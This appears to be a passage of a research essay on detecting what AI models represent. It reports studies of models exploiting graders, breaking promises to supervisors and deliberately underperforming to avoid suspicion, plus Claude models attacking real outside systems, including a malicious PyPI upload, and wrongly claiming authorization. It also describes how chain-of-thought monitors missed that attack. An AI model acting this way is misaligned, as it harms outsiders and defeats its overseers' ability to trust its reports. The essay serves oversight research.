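The grid world that the Alignment Research Center proposed would allow a cleaner experiment, because the researchers would know where every object was. A robot pushes rocks and the diamond around for 200 steps, and then a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. A model learns to predict the readings of two cameras and a pressure plate from the starting positions and the robot's moves. Researchers could then search for moves that the model predicts will produce good readings, as the vault's planner does, and compare the model's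 activations for plans that trap the robber with those for plans that fool the sensors. They could also include plans that fool the sensors but leave the diamond alone.

Christiano expected this to be an easy case for ELK, but thought the model would probably need to forecast more than the sensor readings to learn how the grid world works. That would make the experiment less informative about the argument from selection, because a model that learns to forecast the whole grid has to track the diamond even when the cameras and the plate don't depend on it.

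### What models write about their graders

Reinforcement learning often trains a language model on the output of a *grader*, an automated process that scores its work, such as a set of tests for a program. The grader has the same role as the score in the vault. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing reward or reasoning about how it earns it. The paper uses the term *reward-seeking* only for a model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

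Some models state openly that they are exploiting a flawed measure. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript from late in the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. A user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model explicitly set the user's request aside in its reasoning. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

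A model can target a grader without writing about it. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but aimed their final action at it in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of each version's transcripts, the model targeted the grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues also describe an evaluation in which GPT-5.6 Sol added code to its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. It is hard to see how a model could do this without representing something about the tests, since it had to look for the information before it could use it. But we can't tell from the behaviour alone what the model represented.

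Activations provide more direct evidence. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Højmark and colleagues summarize stronger evidence from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Probes on Claude Fable 5 could distinguish environments that were easier to exploit from harder ones, and the difference grew during training. When researchers altered the activations to suppress the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

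This is close to what the argument from selection needs. Probes on the activations detected whether an environment was easy to exploit, and suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour. However, these results concern different facts. A model could use its representation of the grader to earn reward without separately representing which rewards were undeserved.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

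A model whose goal is to please its grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed by training two copies of each model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and manuals. Stating a new belief in the prompt might not have worked, because a capable model may recognize the statement as a test.

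The documents for one copy describe a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer the opposite. The documents for the other copy reverse these preferences. If R is the rate at which a copy writes code in style f, the measure of reward-seeking is

R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f).

A positive result means the copies side with the grader. The documents never describe how a model behaves, so they give the copies no behaviour to imitate.

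The researchers needed the grader's and users' preferences to conflict because a model that learns only what its grader wants may conclude that users want the same thing. They had seen a similar inference when they described only one preference at a time. After training a model to please OpenAI's leadership, they gave it documents about a fictional European law that required a certain style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

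To check the method, they applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They then applied it to four saved versions of o3 from a training run that aimed only at capabilities. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose during the run. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the law, the preference changed much less.

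The researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it needs the tool to finish the job. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the job and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other's reverse this:

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
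|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The early version's odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high under the first belief, and the late version's were about 68 times as high. The same pattern appeared in a second task, which involved falsifying a report.

A fixed habit of breaking promises would have produced the same rate in both versions. For the rates to differ this much, the late version must have applied what it had learned about the grader in the documents to the scoring of its current task. In one transcript the researchers selected, the model also stated the harm. It planned to make the promise and then use the tool, and wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor."

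The evidence about training is limited to a single run of one family of models, mostly on short coding tasks. Training on documents may also change more than the intended belief. Højmark and colleagues suspect, for example, that their documents made honesty more salient in general, because both early copies broke fewer promises than the original model. More capable models may notice that someone has implanted a belief and hide what they would otherwise do.

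The experiment also doesn't show that a model recognizes a particular exploit as an exploit. Højmark and colleagues came closer to showing this with two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks, which had learned to edit the test files. On short programming tasks, one model's average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points before it learned to cheat to 86 afterwards. The other's rose from 2 to 15. The documents didn't mention editing test files, so the first model at least seems to have learned something more general about pleasing its grader than that one trick.

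Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to strengthen this tendency, because paying attention to the grader works in many different environments. Suppose a model trains equally often on 1,000 tasks, each with its own flaw in the tests. A general procedure for working out what the grader checks has to represent something about the grader, and it can earn extra reward on every task. Training therefore has 1,000 times as many chances to reinforce it as to reinforce a memorized trick that works on only one task.

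The same argument gives less reason to expect a representation in a planner that has only worked in one vault with the same cameras, because a memorized trick could work equally well there. Evidence from language models with highly varied training therefore may not apply to such a planner.

### Evidence of harm that a model explained away

A model can also have plenty of evidence that it is doing harm and not act on it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models had internet access because of a configuration error, although they had been told in their instructions that they had none.

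In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site that most Python software comes from, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model used credentials leaked by one of those machines to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it generally described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

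The exercise did not reward the damage to outsiders, and the secret would have been worth the same if every other system had been simulated. In five places, the model's reasoning included the observation that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real. None of these steps was harmful, but they show that a model can leave a question unresolved when the answer doesn't affect its plan.

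Anthropic tested whether the model could have recognized that it was acting on real systems. It showed the results of the model's actions one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the results as real for only about 1% of its actions. It treated them as part of the simulation for 72% and didn't address whether they were real for the remaining 27%.

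The fresh copies' answers show that Mythos 5 could work out from the evidence that the system was real, but not that it did so during the attack. Their answers would be weaker evidence if they also called most simulated systems real. The comparison suggests that an overseer could get a better answer by showing the evidence to a copy that has not been pursuing the task.

Anthropic also replayed the moment just before the model committed to the upload. When signs that the internet was real were added, the share of runs in which the model's reasoning said it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead in about 45% of runs either way, so it could state that the harm might be real without this changing what it did. Only an explicit statement that a host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for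 a simulated way to upload it in 22% of runs.

Claude Opus 4.7 provides an even clearer example, because its reasoning described its target as a real company. It attacked anyway, on the assumption that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic replayed this attack with different additions:

| Added to the transcript | Runs in which the model acted against the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
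| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Evidence that the attack was unauthorized made a difference, but more evidence that the company was real made almost none. The overseer's question also mattered. When Anthropic asked the model whether it had authorization, the model said yes in 75% of samples. When Anthropic then asked who had given the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission.

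### When the written reasoning is silent

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In its later assessment, Anthropic regretted relying only on what the models had written. Written reasoning can be misleading as well as incomplete. Anthropic tested monitors that check a model's reasoning for sabotage and recklessness, and found that the monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

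How much silence tells us depends on how often a model writes down what it has computed. Suppose there is a probability p that a model has computed some harm, and that if it has, it mentions the harm with probability s. If it never mentions a harm it hasn't computed, then after a silent run

P(computed | silent) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

If p is 50% and s is 90%, silence reduces the probability to about 9%. If s is only 30%, the probability is still about 41%.

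Several findings suggest that s is falling. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues studied how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control the content of their written reasoning. Models that predicted ordinary text better before further training also reasoned better silently, and some changes in architecture also improved silent reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring to become harder as models improve.

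In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, LessWrong contributor draganover (2026) compiles further evidence that better text prediction goes with more silent reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information than earlier models' reasoning did. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had already called the chance to read a model's reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity".

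If a model never mentions a harm, these findings make it harder to conclude that it hasn't computed the harm, but they don't show that it has. A model that can do a calculation without writing it out may still not do it if its task doesn't require it, as with the predictor that stopped tracking the diamond.

Some newer models do much of their reasoning in internal states that they never turn into words. Researchers can apply probes to these states or train a decoder to translate them into text. But *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) says it is unclear whether such methods recover what written reasoning would have revealed.

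### When a probe finds something

A positive result from reading a model's activations also needs checking. Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in ordinary language to look for unstated doubts in the Mythos 5 transcript. The model's text explicitly referred to a simulation in 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19%) the tool's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. A second tool, which compares activations with those that usually precede certain words, found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

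Anthropic regards this as weak evidence. The first tool can produce false details, and the second showed only a small difference. Both tools' output can also reflect what a text is doing rather than an unstated thought. In about 4% of the model's answers to follow-up questions, the first tool repeatedly described the model as rationalizing, for example as "building a justification for continuing". The model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so the description might just summarize its answer.

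Even if some activations represented the internet as real, they may not have affected what the model did. A model that reads a web page usually represents many facts about it that don't affect its next action, so experiments that alter a representation are more informative than probes alone.

Altering activations may disrupt other things the model needs. Højmark and colleagues raise this concern about their own method and suggest that it could also apply to altered activations. If a model earns less reward after researchers suppress its representation of the grader, it may have lost its means of exploiting the grader or just become worse at the task. Suppressing an unrelated representation by the same amount would help distinguish these explanations.

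In the vault example, Shimi's economical predictor stores "simulation" as the source of the video once the sensors have been fooled. If the predictor used this value as Shimi described, changing it back to "room" just before the robot arm moved would make the predictor track the real diamond again and forecast an empty pedestal. General damage to the predictor would be unlikely to produce that specific forecast. A researcher would find no such value to change in a predictor that works like the Fermat test.
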